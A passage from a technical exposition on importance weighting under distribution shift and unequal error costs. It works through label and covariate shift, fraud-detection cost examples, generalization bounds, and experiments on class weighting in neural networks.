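Suppose 10% of the source patients are ill, and the classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. In the target country it flags 31% of patients. If a share π of them is ill, the flagged share is 0.10 + 0.70π, so π is 30%. The weights are 3 for the ill and 0.78 for the healthy. The classifier can be inaccurate, but it has to tell the classes apart to some degree. If it flagged only 20% of the ill, the flagged share would be 0.10 + 0.10π, and an error of one percentage point in that share would shift the estimate of π by ten percentage points.

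The smallest singular value of C, written σ, measures how well the classifier separates the classes. It is 1/k for a perfect classifier and balanced classes, and zero for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Simply inverting C can go badly wrong when σ is small. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues instead estimate the shift w − 1 with a penalty on its size, and then multiply the estimate by a factor λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the method doesn't weight at all. Their bound on the risk of the trained model compared with the best model in the class is the sum of three parts:

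- 2𝓡 + min{ M√(ln(2/δ)/m), 2M ln(2/δ)/m + √(2 d2 ln(2/δ)/m) }
- (1 − λ) · ‖w − 1‖
- λ · (estimation error of the weights)

Here 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the weighted losses of the class can match random signs, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector with one entry per class. The minimum takes whichever is smaller of a margin based on the maximum weight and a margin based on the second moment. (The paper describes d2 as a mean of w² under the target distribution, but its formula is the mean under the source.) The estimation error is of order

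(1/σ) · ( ‖w − 1‖ √(ln(k/δ)/n_s) + √(ln(1/δ)/n_s) + √(ln(1/δ)/n_t) )

for n_s labelled source examples and n_t unlabelled target inputs. The number of input dimensions doesn't appear, which is the main advantage over covariate shift.

As a rule of thumb that ignores logarithms, they also suggest applying the weights in full when n_t is at least 1/(‖w − 1‖²(σ − 1/√n_s)²). With 10,000 source patients, the classifier that flags 80% of the ill requires about 55 target patients, and the one that flags 20% requires about 250,000. In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and MNIST, partly applied weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights when target data were scarce.

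All of this depends on the distribution of inputs within each class staying the same. That condition would fail if ill volunteers had stronger symptoms than other ill people. The classifier would then detect a smaller share of ill people in the general population than among the volunteers, and the equations would underestimate how many people are ill.

### Ratios without a maximum

For covariate shift, recent work concentrates on the case where w has no maximum. Liu and colleagues avoid estimating w directly. They mix P and Q, with a share α of P, and estimate the ratio of P to the mixture:

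φ = w / (αw + 1 − α)

This relative ratio never exceeds 1/α, however large w is. They estimate φ with a kernel method, cap the estimate, and convert it back to w. For α = ½, φ is twice the probability s from the classifier method, so the conversion magnifies errors in the same way, but the cap limits how much.

If φ has smoothness s₀ ≥ ½, the error of its estimate shrinks like n^(−s₀/(2s₀+1)), which is the best possible rate. The root mean squared error of the weights shrinks more slowly. If w has a finite moment of order k, the exponent is multiplied by 1 − 4/k. The theorem allows any k above 2, but the bound only shrinks with more data if k is above 4. For normal distributions with the same centre, this requires σ_Q/σ_P to be above 0.87, while d2 is finite when the ratio is above 0.71. So for some shifts, the bounds with known weights work well, but this result does not guarantee that the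 weights can be learned.

When every moment is finite, regression by kernel methods with squared loss and the estimated weights comes close to the best rate possible with exact weights. With m labelled examples, this needs about m^(1 + 1/(2s₀)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For 10,000 labelled examples, that is a million at s₀ = 1 and 100 million at s₀ = ½, ignoring constants. The result assumes that the kernel's function class contains the true regression function.

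An alternative, used in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, is to cap every candidate function at B before the least-squares fit, instead of capping the finished estimate. The best candidate is then min(w, B), and the number of examples needed to get close to it depends on B and not on the higher moments of w. If the class of candidates doesn't contain w, there is an additional error that can't be determined from the data.

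One can estimate the bias from the cap by subtracting the average fitted weight on a fresh source sample from 1. This works because the mean of w is 1, so the weight that the cap removes is E_Q[(w − B)⁺] = 1 − E_Q[min(w, B)], where the superscript + means that negative values count as zero. In one of the paper's examples, Q is uniform between 0 and 1 and w(x) = 1/(2√x). The second moment of w is infinite, but the bias is only 1/(4B), or 0.01 for a cap of 25.

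However, the guarantee requires a number of unlabelled source inputs that grows like B⁴/ε⁴ for a mean absolute error of ε. That is about 4 × 10¹³ inputs for B = 25 and ε = 0.01. The capped fit is also a nonconvex problem, so an optimizer may not find the best candidate.

The paper's experiment suggests that much less data can be enough in practice. It uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 80%. A miss is a 0–1 loss, so E_Q|w − ŵ| also bounds the expected shortfall in coverage. On photographs of 182 species from wildlife cameras in new locations, unweighted sets contained the true label noticeably less than 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, coverage was most consistently close to 80% with capped weights, but with caps of 40 and 80 it again fell significantly short.

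### Weighting in a learned representation

Some differences between P and Q have nothing to do with the label. The weight on an input reflects every difference, so irrelevant ones add variance without correcting any bias. Suppose a function r(x) summarizes the input and keeps everything that matters for predicting the label. A model that uses only r(x) has the same risk if one replaces w by its average over all inputs with the same summary,

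w̄(r) = E_Q[w | r(x) = r]

which is the ratio of the two distributions of r(x). Averaging can't increase the second moment. In the example of ten independent traits, d2 is 395 and 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 25. If only one trait affects repayment, weighting by that trait alone brings d2 down to 1.82 and the effective sample size up to 5,500.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues learn the summary from labelled source data, estimate the density ratio of the summaries with a classifier, and then train a weighted model, using separate data for each step (*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, 2026). If inputs have p dimensions, summaries have d, and all the functions involved have smoothness β, the excess risk is at most of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms. Estimating the weights from the full inputs gives n^(−β/(2β+p)). For β = 1, p = 100 and d = 5,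 halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data with the summary and 2¹⁰² times as much without it.

These rates assume that the learned summary loses no information about the label and that w lies between two positive constants, so they don't cover unbounded weights. A more general version of the bound adds a term for lost information, but the size of that term is hard to know. The summary is learned from source labels, so it may drop a feature that matters mainly for inputs that are rare under Q. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants that differed in whether and where they applied weights.

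### Two estimates instead of one

Another approach is to predict the missing target labels and use weights only to correct the predictions. Let g(x) be the true mean label at x, and let ĝ be a model of it. Lam and colleagues estimate the average label under P by averaging ĝ over the target inputs and adding the weighted average of the residuals y − ĝ over the source examples. Residuals are usually smaller than the labels themselves, so a large weight does less harm. The mean of this estimate differs from the truth by

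E_P[ĝ − g] + E_Q[ŵ(g − ĝ)] = E_Q[(ŵ − w)(g − ĝ)]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean squared error of ŵ times that of ĝ. The estimate is therefore accurate if either error is very small and the other isn't huge, a property known as double robustness. At smoothness θ = 2, the estimate converges at a rate of n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) for kernel mean matching.

Lee and Ma (2025) extend this to training in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*. For squared loss, they prove that the excess risk is at most four times the product of the two errors, plus a term for the complexity of the model class and sampling terms of order 1/√m and 1/√n_t. If each error shrinks like n^(−1/4), the product shrinks like n^(−1/2), while the bound for plain weighting would shrink only like n^(−1/4).

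The bound assumes that ŵ has a maximum, and this maximum multiplies the sampling terms. It doesn't require w to have a maximum, but d2 must be finite, because otherwise the error of ŵ would be infinite. The bound also assumes that the model class contains g, and in that case it is less clear that training needs weights.

Lee and Ma also claim a faster rate of 1/n for models with a fixed number of parameters, however poor ŵ and ĝ are. This can't be right unless at least one of the two estimates is good. Suppose that P = Q, every label is 0, and the model is a single constant. If ŵ is 2 everywhere instead of 1 and ĝ is 0.5 everywhere, their method returns 0.5 + 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 for any amount of data.

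### What one can check, and what one must assume

Unlabelled data allow several checks on estimated weights. On a fresh source sample, the average weight should be close to 1, and the weighted average of any feature should match its plain average over the target inputs. The bank could compare incomes or ages this way. A mismatch shows that the weights are wrong, but a match checks the weights only for the features compared. For label shift, σ shows whether the classifier separates the classes well enough.

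Unlabelled samples cannot show whether the relation between label and input is the same under P and Q. The bank's past customers without a credit history may have repaid well because a loan officer interviewed each of them. Their repayment rate would then be a poor guide to that of future applicants who get no interview, even if the weights are exact.

The other assumption is coverage, which means that Q must give some probability to every region where P has mass. Suppose 5% of future applicants come from a country where the bank has never lent. Exact weights would average 0.95 over the records, but this shortfall disappears if the estimator scales its weights to average 1. The model could be wrong about all these applicants, and collecting more records from Q would not reveal the errors.

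Data can show that coverage is poor without showing whether it is missing entirely. About ten of 200 new applications would come from that country, but none of the 10,000 records do. A group with a probability of 0.03% under Q would also be missing from 5% of samples of 10,000 records. The correct weight could therefore be 167 or larger, or there could be no weight that works. With many input dimensions, it is also unclear what counts as a region, because every application differs from every record in some respect. A learned summary can restore coverage by treating new applicants like old ones, but this works only if they are alike in the ways that matter for repayment.

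Using labels from the target distribution avoids both assumptions. With about 1,400 labelled applications from P, Hoeffding's inequality gives a fixed model a margin of 0.033, the same as with 10,000 weighted records whose weights are exact. With 200 labelled applications, the margin is 0.087.

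## Unequal costs of error and rare classes

Cost weights avoid the bank's two main difficulties with importance weights. Someone sets the costs instead of estimating them from unlabelled data, and the training examples come from the population on which the model will be used. But cost weights can still be very unequal, usually when the high-cost errors are on a rare class, such as fraudulent payments or patients with an uncommon disease.

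### The cost matrix and the decision threshold

Suppose a bank screens card transactions for fraud, with fraudulent transactions as the positive class and legitimate ones as the negative class. A cost matrix lists the cost of every combination of prediction and true class. If correct predictions cost nothing, the only entries that matter are c_FP, the cost of a false positive (refusing a legitimate transaction), and c_FN, the cost of a false negative (approving a fraudulent one).

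Let p be the probability that a particular transaction is fraudulent, given what the bank knows about it. Refusing it costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average, and approving it costs p · c_FN. Refusing is therefore at least as cheap when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan derived this threshold in 2001. It is one half when the two errors cost the same. If a missed fraud costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a bank should refuse a transaction that has a 0.2% probability of being fraudulent.

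The formula also covers cases where correct predictions have costs or benefits, because the decision depends only on the difference in cost between the wrong and the right prediction within each class. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction of x dollars is worth $20 to the bank and approving it loses the bank x dollars, so c_FN is x + 20. Approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of x and refusing it loses $20, so c_FP is 0.02x + 20. The threshold is about 15% for a $100 transaction and 2.9% for a $2,000 one.

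Elkan warns against measuring the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. His example is the matrix published with a German dataset of loan applicants, which has a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two cases. Refusing has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusing should be equal. With one customer of each of the four types, the bank loses 5 and gains 1, a net loss of 4. With four customers who all borrow and repay, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but under the published matrix it is 6. The mistake doesn't change the bank's decisions, because the corrected matrix has the same differences within each class and therefore the same threshold, 1/6.

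### Costs as a change of distribution

Write c(x,y) for the cost of an error on an example with input x and label y, and c̄ for the mean of c under Q. Multiplying and dividing by c̄ gives

mean cost of h = Σ Q(x,y) · c(x,y) · L_h(x,y) = c̄ · Σ P(x,y) · L_h(x,y), where P(x,y) = Q(x,y) · c(x,y) / c̄

P sums to 1, so it is a probability distribution. It gives each example a probability proportional to its cost times its frequency under Q. The mean cost under Q is then the ordinary error rate under P times a constant that is the same for every model. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) stated this as a theorem in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. P doesn't describe a real population here, but the proofs of the bounds don't require it to.

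The importance weight is w = c/c̄, which has mean 1, so the earlier bounds apply with

M = c_max / c̄ and d2 = E_Q[c²] / c̄²

Neither quantity changes if the bank switches from dollars to cents, so neither depends on the arbitrary scale of the cost weights. Multiplying a margin by c̄ converts it back into money. If transaction size has no limit, M is infinite, but the bounds that require only a finite d2 still hold as long as the mean of c² is finite.

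### A rare class with expensive errors

Suppose 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $1. The bank has m = 100,000 labelled transactions, about 100 of them fraudulent, and δ is 0.05. The mean cost weight is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1, or about 2.0. Dividing by it gives a weight of about 500 for a fraud and 0.5 for a legitimate transaction, so frauds make up half of P. Then

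d2 ≈ 0.001 × 500² + 0.999 × 0.5² ≈ 250

and the effective sample size is about 400, four times the number of frauds.

For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a useless margin of 1.9, while Bernstein's gives 0.13, or about $0.26 per transaction. Approving everything and refusing everything each have a risk of 0.5, or $1 per transaction. The Bernstein bound can therefore show that a good model beats both policies, but it can't reliably separate a model with a risk of 0.05 from one with 0.15.

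The table keeps everything the same except the cost of a missed fraud.

| Cost of a missed fraud | Maximum weight M | d2 | Effective sample size | Bernstein margin | Risk of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| $10 | 9.9 | 1.08 | 93,000 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| $100 | 91 | 9.1 | 11,000 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| $1,000 | 500 | 250 | 400 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| $10,000 | 909 | 827 | 121 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
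| $100,000 | 990 | 980 | 102 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

Let s be the frauds' share of P. Once frauds dominate d2, the effective sample size is approximately the number of frauds divided by s². It is four times the number of frauds when s is one half, and approaches the number of frauds as s approaches 1. The sample contains 100 frauds whatever they cost, so the weight adds no information about fraud and only determines how much of the result depends on those 100. The uncertainty in dollars grows with the cost, from $0.26 per transaction at $1,000 to about $26 at $100,000.

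Adding legitimate transactions would hardly help, but collecting more frauds separately would help if the bank can find old ones that resemble those it will face. With 1,000 frauds and 99,000 legitimate transactions, the weight of a fraud falls to 50 and the effective sample size rises to about 4,000.

### Rejection sampling and rebalancing

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe proposed sampling from P instead of weighting. Their method keeps each example with probability c/c_max, which is von Neumann's rejection sampling applied to costs. In the example, it keeps every fraud and one in a thousand legitimate transactions, leaving about 200 examples, half of them frauds. Any learning algorithm can use this sample, including one that can't handle weights. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.087 for 200 unweighted examples.

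Rejection sampling discards about 99,800 legitimate transactions, and how much this matters depends on the model's errors. For a model that misses 20% of frauds and refuses 2% of legitimate transactions, the estimated risk has a standard deviation of about 0.022 with either weighting or rejection sampling, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 frauds that both methods use. For a model that misses 2% of frauds and refuses 20% of legitimate transactions, the standard deviation is 0.007 with weighting but still 0.022 with rejection sampling, because the discarded transactions would have given an almost exact estimate of the false alarm rate. To recover some of this information, Zadrozny and colleagues repeat the sampling, train a model on each sample and combine the models' predictions by voting. Each repetition reuses the 100 frauds and picks new legitimate transactions.

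Elkan's rule for rebalancing a training set leads to the same proportions. For an algorithm that predicts whichever class is more probable, he multiplies the number of negatives by c_FP/c_FN, here 1/1,000. The resulting model's probabilities are too high for the real population, and Elkan proves a correction formula that amounts to multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the real odds of fraud to the odds in the training set. A probability of 0.9 from the balanced sample has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these by 1/999 gives odds of 1 to 111, a real probability of about 0.9%, which is still above the threshold of 0.1%.

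Elkan himself recommends against rebalancing for the standard learning methods of the time. He prefers to train on the data as they are, estimate probabilities and then apply the threshold. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of how common each class is. For decision trees, Elkan proves that the choice of which attribute to split on doesn't depend on the class proportions if the measure of impurity is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and he expects only a small effect for other common measures. Pruning is more sensitive to the proportions. When all classes except one are rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the whole tree to a single leaf that always predicts the common class, so he advises pruning little or not at all. His recommendation requires accurate probabilities near the threshold, and with 100 frauds it is hard to tell a 0.05%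 chance of fraud from a 0.2% chance.

### Bounds in terms of class counts

The Bernstein margin is larger than it has to be, partly because it allows for variation in the number of frauds in the sample. One can remove this by treating the two classes separately. Given the labels, the m₊ positives in the sample are independent draws from all positives, and the m₋ negatives are independent draws from all negatives. Let a be the share of positives that a fixed model misses and b the share of negatives on which it raises a false alarm. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ/2 for each class, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

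a ≤ â + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m₊) ) and b ≤ b̂ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m₋) )

where â and b̂ are the rates in the sample. The margins are 0.136 for a and 0.004 for b. The risk under P is s · a + (1 − s) · b, so with s equal to one half its margin is 0.070, about half of Bernstein's. The total sample size m doesn't appear in the larger of the two terms at all.

This bound requires the true frequency of fraud, because s depends on it. If the bank estimates the frequency from the same sample, the estimate is typically off by about 10% of its value, which adds to the error. The bound also becomes looser when the bank chooses among many models. For a class of a million models, the margin on the share of missed frauds rises from 0.136 to 0.30.

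### Measures of performance for rare classes

People who work with rare classes often replace the error rate with another measure, so that a model can't score well by ignoring the rare class. The balanced loss is the average of the error rates within each class. It is a cost-weighted loss in which an error on class y costs 1/p(y), where p(y) is the frequency of the class. After scaling to mean 1, the weight with n classes is 1/(n · p(y)), and the effective sample size is

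n² / Σ_k (1/m_k)

where m_k is the number of examples in class k. This is n times the harmonic mean of the class counts, so the smallest classes determine most of it. With five classes of 5,000 examples and five of 50, it is 990 out of a total of 25,250.

The F1 score is harder to analyse because it is a ratio, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the frequencies of correct alarms, false alarms and missed positives. An error's effect on a ratio depends on all the other predictions, so bounds for averages don't apply directly. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, show that the model with the best ratio also minimizes an ordinary cost-weighted loss, whose costs depend on the best achievable ratio. If the best achievable F1 score is F*, their formula gives c_FP = F* and c_FN = 2 − F*, up to a common factor.

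The decision threshold is therefore F*/2. If F*, the best possible F1, is 0.8, a missed positive gets 1.5 times the weight of a false alarm, and if it is 0.2, nine times the weight. The weights are more unequal for harder problems. F* is unknown before training, so in practice one has to search for it.

### A separate confidence margin for each class

The class counts also appear in bounds for rich model classes, which are too large for bounds based on counting models. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove one in *Balancing the Scales* using confidence margins, which are different from the margin of a bound. Suppose the model gives each input a score h(x) and predicts positive when the score is at least zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, a positive product y · h(x) means the prediction is correct, and its size shows how confident the model is. The margin loss with parameter ρ is 1 when y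 · h(x) is zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as y · h(x) rises to ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never less than the 0–1 loss.

The new element is a separate parameter for each class, ρ₊ and ρ₋. For linear models whose weight vector has length at most Λ, and inputs of length at most r, the bound is, with probability at least 1 − δ for all models at once,

R(h) ≤ margin loss on the sample + (2Λr/m) · √( m₊/ρ₊² + m₋/ρ₋² ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

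Here R(h) is the unweighted error rate under Q. The middle term bounds the Rademacher complexity of the scores after dividing each one by the ρ of its class. An example in class k contributes a vector of length at most r/ρ_k, and the sum of these vectors with random signs has average length at most the square root of the sum of their squared lengths.

Larger values of ρ shrink this term but raise the margin loss. If the gap between the classes fixes the sum of ρ₊ and ρ₋, the term is smallest when each ρ is proportional to the cube root of the number of examples in its class. For 100 frauds and 99,900 legitimate transactions, the best ρ₋ is ten times ρ₊, which makes the term 42% smaller than with equal values. With many classes, Cortes and colleagues express the penalty for other choices as a Rényi divergence of order 3 between the ideal proportions and the chosen ones.

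This puts the decision boundary ten times closer to the frauds than to the legitimate transactions, which seems odd for a bank that worries about missed fraud. An earlier analysis by Cao and colleagues (2019) recommended the reverse. Their values are inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class count, so the frauds would get a ρ about 5.6 times as large. The two analyses disagree mainly because Cao and colleagues considered the balanced loss, while *Balancing the Scales* considers the ordinary error rate, which frauds hardly affect. Approving every transaction has an ordinary error rate of only 0.1%, but the last term of the bound alone is 1.3% for 100,000 transactions, so for this bank the bound can't show that any model is better than approving everything.

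Cortes and colleagues also prove that a loss with unequal class costs isn't Bayes-consistent for the ordinary error rate, meaning that minimizing the loss need not minimize ordinary error, even with unlimited data and every possible model available. They present this as a weakness of cost weighting. The result follows from Elkan's threshold, because unequal costs move the threshold away from one half, which is the best threshold for ordinary error. This is a real objection to using weights only to cope with imbalance, but the bank uses them to move the threshold.

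Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, extend the margin bound to costs that vary by example. They apply the extended bound to routing, where a program decides which of several existing models, called experts, should handle each input. The cost of a choice can combine the expert's errors with the price of running it. They convert these costs into a probability distribution over experts, much as costs became P above, so an expert that is seldom the best choice becomes a rare class.

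The extended bound requires costs between 0 and 1, so the bank would have to divide its costs by the largest one, $1,000. In the simplest version, the confidence term is then 0.0039, or $3.87 per transaction after scaling back. This is the same as Hoeffding's margin and nearly four times the cost of approving everything. The bound applies to infinite model classes, but it depends on the largest cost and not on d2.

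One experiment used three experts that covered 70%, 20% and 10% of the classes in the image dataset Tiny ImageNet. An earlier routing method sent 0.04% of the images to the third expert. The new method sent it 10%, and the error rate fell from 34.9% to 33.7%. Since the comparison is with another routing method, it gives little indication of how the new loss would do against plain weights.

### How the new losses did against plain weights

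The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, so training can't minimize it directly and instead minimizes a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy. *Balancing the Scales* derives a substitute called IMMAX from its bound, which divides the differences between class scores by the ρ of the true class. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) studies two families of substitutes for the balanced loss. Generalized class-aware losses (GCA) multiply the loss by 1/p(y) and also divide the scores by a class-specific ρ. Generalized logit-adjusted losses (GLA) use no weights. During training they add a multiple of the logarithm of the class frequency to each class's score, which favors common classes, so the model has to learn to offset that advantage.

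The guarantees for these two families are consistency bounds, which limit how much balanced loss can remain when the substitute is within t of its minimum. They don't involve the sample size. For the simplest member of each family, when the model class contains the best possible model, the excess balanced loss, summed over classes, is at most

- √(2t) / p_min for GLA
- √(2t / p_min) for GCA

where p_min is the frequency of the rarest class. In the fraud example p_min is 0.001, so guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 takes a t of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for GLA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for GCA. Both are probably far too small to verify on 100,000 transactions.

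The advantage of GCA is also smaller than it seems, because its loss already contains the factor 1/p(y). If a model falls short only on the rarest class, t is about 1/p_min times as large for GCA as for GLA, and the two bounds are the same. Cortes and colleagues prove the GCA bound with every ρ set to 1, which makes the simplest GCA loss ordinary class-weighted cross-entropy. The bound therefore applies equally to plain class weighting and can't explain why the new losses outperform it.

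Both 2025 papers tested their losses on image datasets from which the researchers had removed examples to make some classes rare. The table shows results for datasets whose class sizes decrease gradually, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest. The ordinary error rates come from *Balancing the Scales*. The average class errors come from the paper on balanced classification, which used a slightly different network. LDAM is the loss that Cao and colleagues based on their margins.

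| Training loss | Ordinary error, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary error, CIFAR-100 | Average class error, CIFAR-10 | Average class error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted cross-entropy | 4.35% | 29.95% | 27.2% | 61.5% |
| Cross-entropy with class weights | 6.68% | 36.65% | 28.0% | 62.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 4.25% | 29.81% | 22.3% | 56.2% |
| LDAM | 4.15% | 29.57% | 26.6% | 60.4% |
| IMMAX | 3.44% | 28.49% | – | – |
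| GCA | – | – | 21.9% | 54.0% |
| GLA | – | – | 20.7% | 53.7% |

IMMAX has a lower ordinary error rate than unweighted training, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Its advantage over class weights is larger, at 3 and 8 points, but class weights are a weak baseline here because the test sets had the same imbalance as the training sets. A method that favours rare classes was therefore bound to do worse on ordinary error.

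Average class error is a fairer test of weighting, and by that measure GLA and GCA improve on class weights by 6 to 9 points. The older logit adjustment achieves most of that gain and is within 3 points of the best result on both datasets.

The results for more extreme imbalance are harder to interpret. Cortes and colleagues report that GCA slightly outperforms GLA when the largest class is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and they connect this to GCA's better consistency bound. But in the version of CIFAR-100 where half the classes are rare, the unweighted network's summed class error fell from 60 to 12 as the ratio rose from 100 to 1,000, although the task should have become harder. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and the researchers shrank the test sets in the same proportions as the training sets, so at a ratio of 1,000 the rare classes probably had no test images left and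 couldn't contribute any errors. Even at a ratio of 100, the rarest class has only about one test image, and the reported variation over five training runs doesn't include the uncertainty from such a small test set.

Class weights also did slightly worse than no weights on average class error, the measure they are supposed to improve. The difference was less than a point on either dataset, but theory predicts a clear gain. Cortes and colleagues point to earlier evidence that class weights stop influencing a model once it separates its training examples perfectly, as large neural networks often do.

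## When weighting changes the model that training produces

Generalization bounds only limit the error of the weighted average, so they can't explain why class weights didn't help in the image experiments of Cortes and colleagues. Training can return the same model when the weights change, even if the weighted average is an excellent estimate. For instance, if one model in the hypothesis class predicts best on every kind of input, it has the lowest risk under any weights.

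### Correct and misspecified models

A model class is correctly specified if it contains the true relation between input and label, and misspecified otherwise. Suppose the class consists of straight lines, the loss is squared error, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 under Q and between ½ and 1 under P. The weight is then 2 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half, and d2 is 2.

If the true mean label is x², no line fits it exactly, and the best line depends on the distribution of the inputs. It is x − 1/6 under Q and 1.5x − 0.54 under P. Under P, the first line has a mean squared error of 0.0056 and the second 0.00035, excluding label noise. Unweighted training on examples from Q converges to the first line, so adding more of them does not remove the extra error.

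If the true relation is itself a line, both kinds of training converge to it, and weighting only increases the variance. With m examples and a noise variance of σ², the sampling error is about 2σ²/m without weights and 4σ²/m with them, because the weights discard half of the data.

Both effects matter when the model is misspecified and the sample is small. If the true mean label is x² and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total error on P is about 0.0056 + 0.5/m without weights and 0.0003 + 1/m with them. The unweighted line has lower error up to about 100 examples, although it doesn't converge to the best line for P.

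Shimodaira (2000) already drew this distinction for parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) put the conclusion for correct models in their title, *Maximum likelihood estimation is all you need for well-specified covariate shift*. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extended the distinction to kernel ridge regression, a form of penalized least squares that covers both simple and very flexible model classes. They proved that the fitted model converges to the best approximation of the truth within the class, and that the weights determine the distribution under which "best" is measured. If the class contains the truth, the fitted model converges to the truth whatever the weights.

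Flexible classes can be misspecified too, for example when every function in the class is smooth and the true relationship has a jump. But a more flexible class usually approximates the true relationship more closely, which leaves less error for weighting to correct.

Weights can still help a correctly specified model if its class is very flexible. Lee and Ma describe a result by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) that unweighted kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty reaches the best possible rate if the importance weights are bounded. If the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, a version with capped weights reaches that rate. Weights can matter here probably because the penalty keeps the fitted model away from the truth even when the class contains it.

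### Choosing how strongly to weight

In practice nobody knows how misspecified a model is, so a common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives unweighted training, and λ = 1 gives the full weights. With λ = ½, a weight of 100 becomes 10.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model by least squares for each of a range of powers λ and average the fitted models instead of choosing a single λ. They choose the shares by minimizing an estimate of the error on P, which is the average's distance from the fully weighted model plus a penalty for variance. They prove that if the model is misspecified and the weights are bounded, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the candidates. If the model is correct and the noise is equally large everywhere, no mixture beats the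 unweighted fit, and the shares concentrate near λ = 0 provided that the penalty grows with the sample size, for example as its logarithm.

They tested the method on US birth records, using a small sample from 2016 to predict birth weight in 2024. The table shows the gap between each method's mean squared error and that of the best method in the same trial, averaged over 1,000 trials and given in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

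| Labelled records | No weights | Full weights | Weights capped at the 90th percentile | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.421 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.051 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and capping the weights hardly changed the result. The gap between full and no weighting narrowed to almost nothing at 200 records, as expected if the model is somewhat misspecified. All these differences are small compared with the variance of birth weight, which is roughly 0.3 squared kilograms.

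### Networks that fit every training example

When a neural network classifies every training example correctly, its weighted empirical risk with the 0–1 loss is zero for any positive weights, because every term in the sum is zero. Many different networks have zero risk in this sense, and which one training returns depends on the path the optimizer takes.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights change the model that training produces. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, weighting one class more than the other by factors of up to 256. They trained each version for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, from nine random starting points, and measured what share of new images the networks labelled as dogs.

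Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share. The effect faded as training went on, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. The unregularized networks were between 80% and 85% accurate for all the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of the networks that differed only in their random start. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine starts before comparing weights, which removes some of the random variation.

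Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, because cats and dogs are easy to separate and the ideal classifier might therefore be the same whatever the weights. The network still fitted all the labels, and the weights still made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, however, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

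### The margin argument

The cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the model becomes more confident but never reaches it. For a correctly classified example with a high score s, the loss is close to exp(−s). A weight w on that example gives

w · exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the score by ln w. For a weight of 256 this is about 5.5. The loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so training keeps increasing them, while ln w stays the same. Eventually it is negligible in comparison.

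The smallest example has one positive training point at x = 1, one negative point at x = −1, and a linear score θx + b. The positive point has weight w and the negative point weight 1. Let T be the learning rate times the number of steps. If the steps are small and θ and b start at zero, gradient descent on the exponential loss gives the two points these scores:

s₊ = ln(1 + 2wT) and s₋ = ln(1 + 2T)

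The decision boundary divides the gap between the points in the ratio s₊ to s₋. The table gives the share of the gap on the positive side.

| Weight on the positive point | T = 1 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 76% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 85% | 63% | 58% | 50% |

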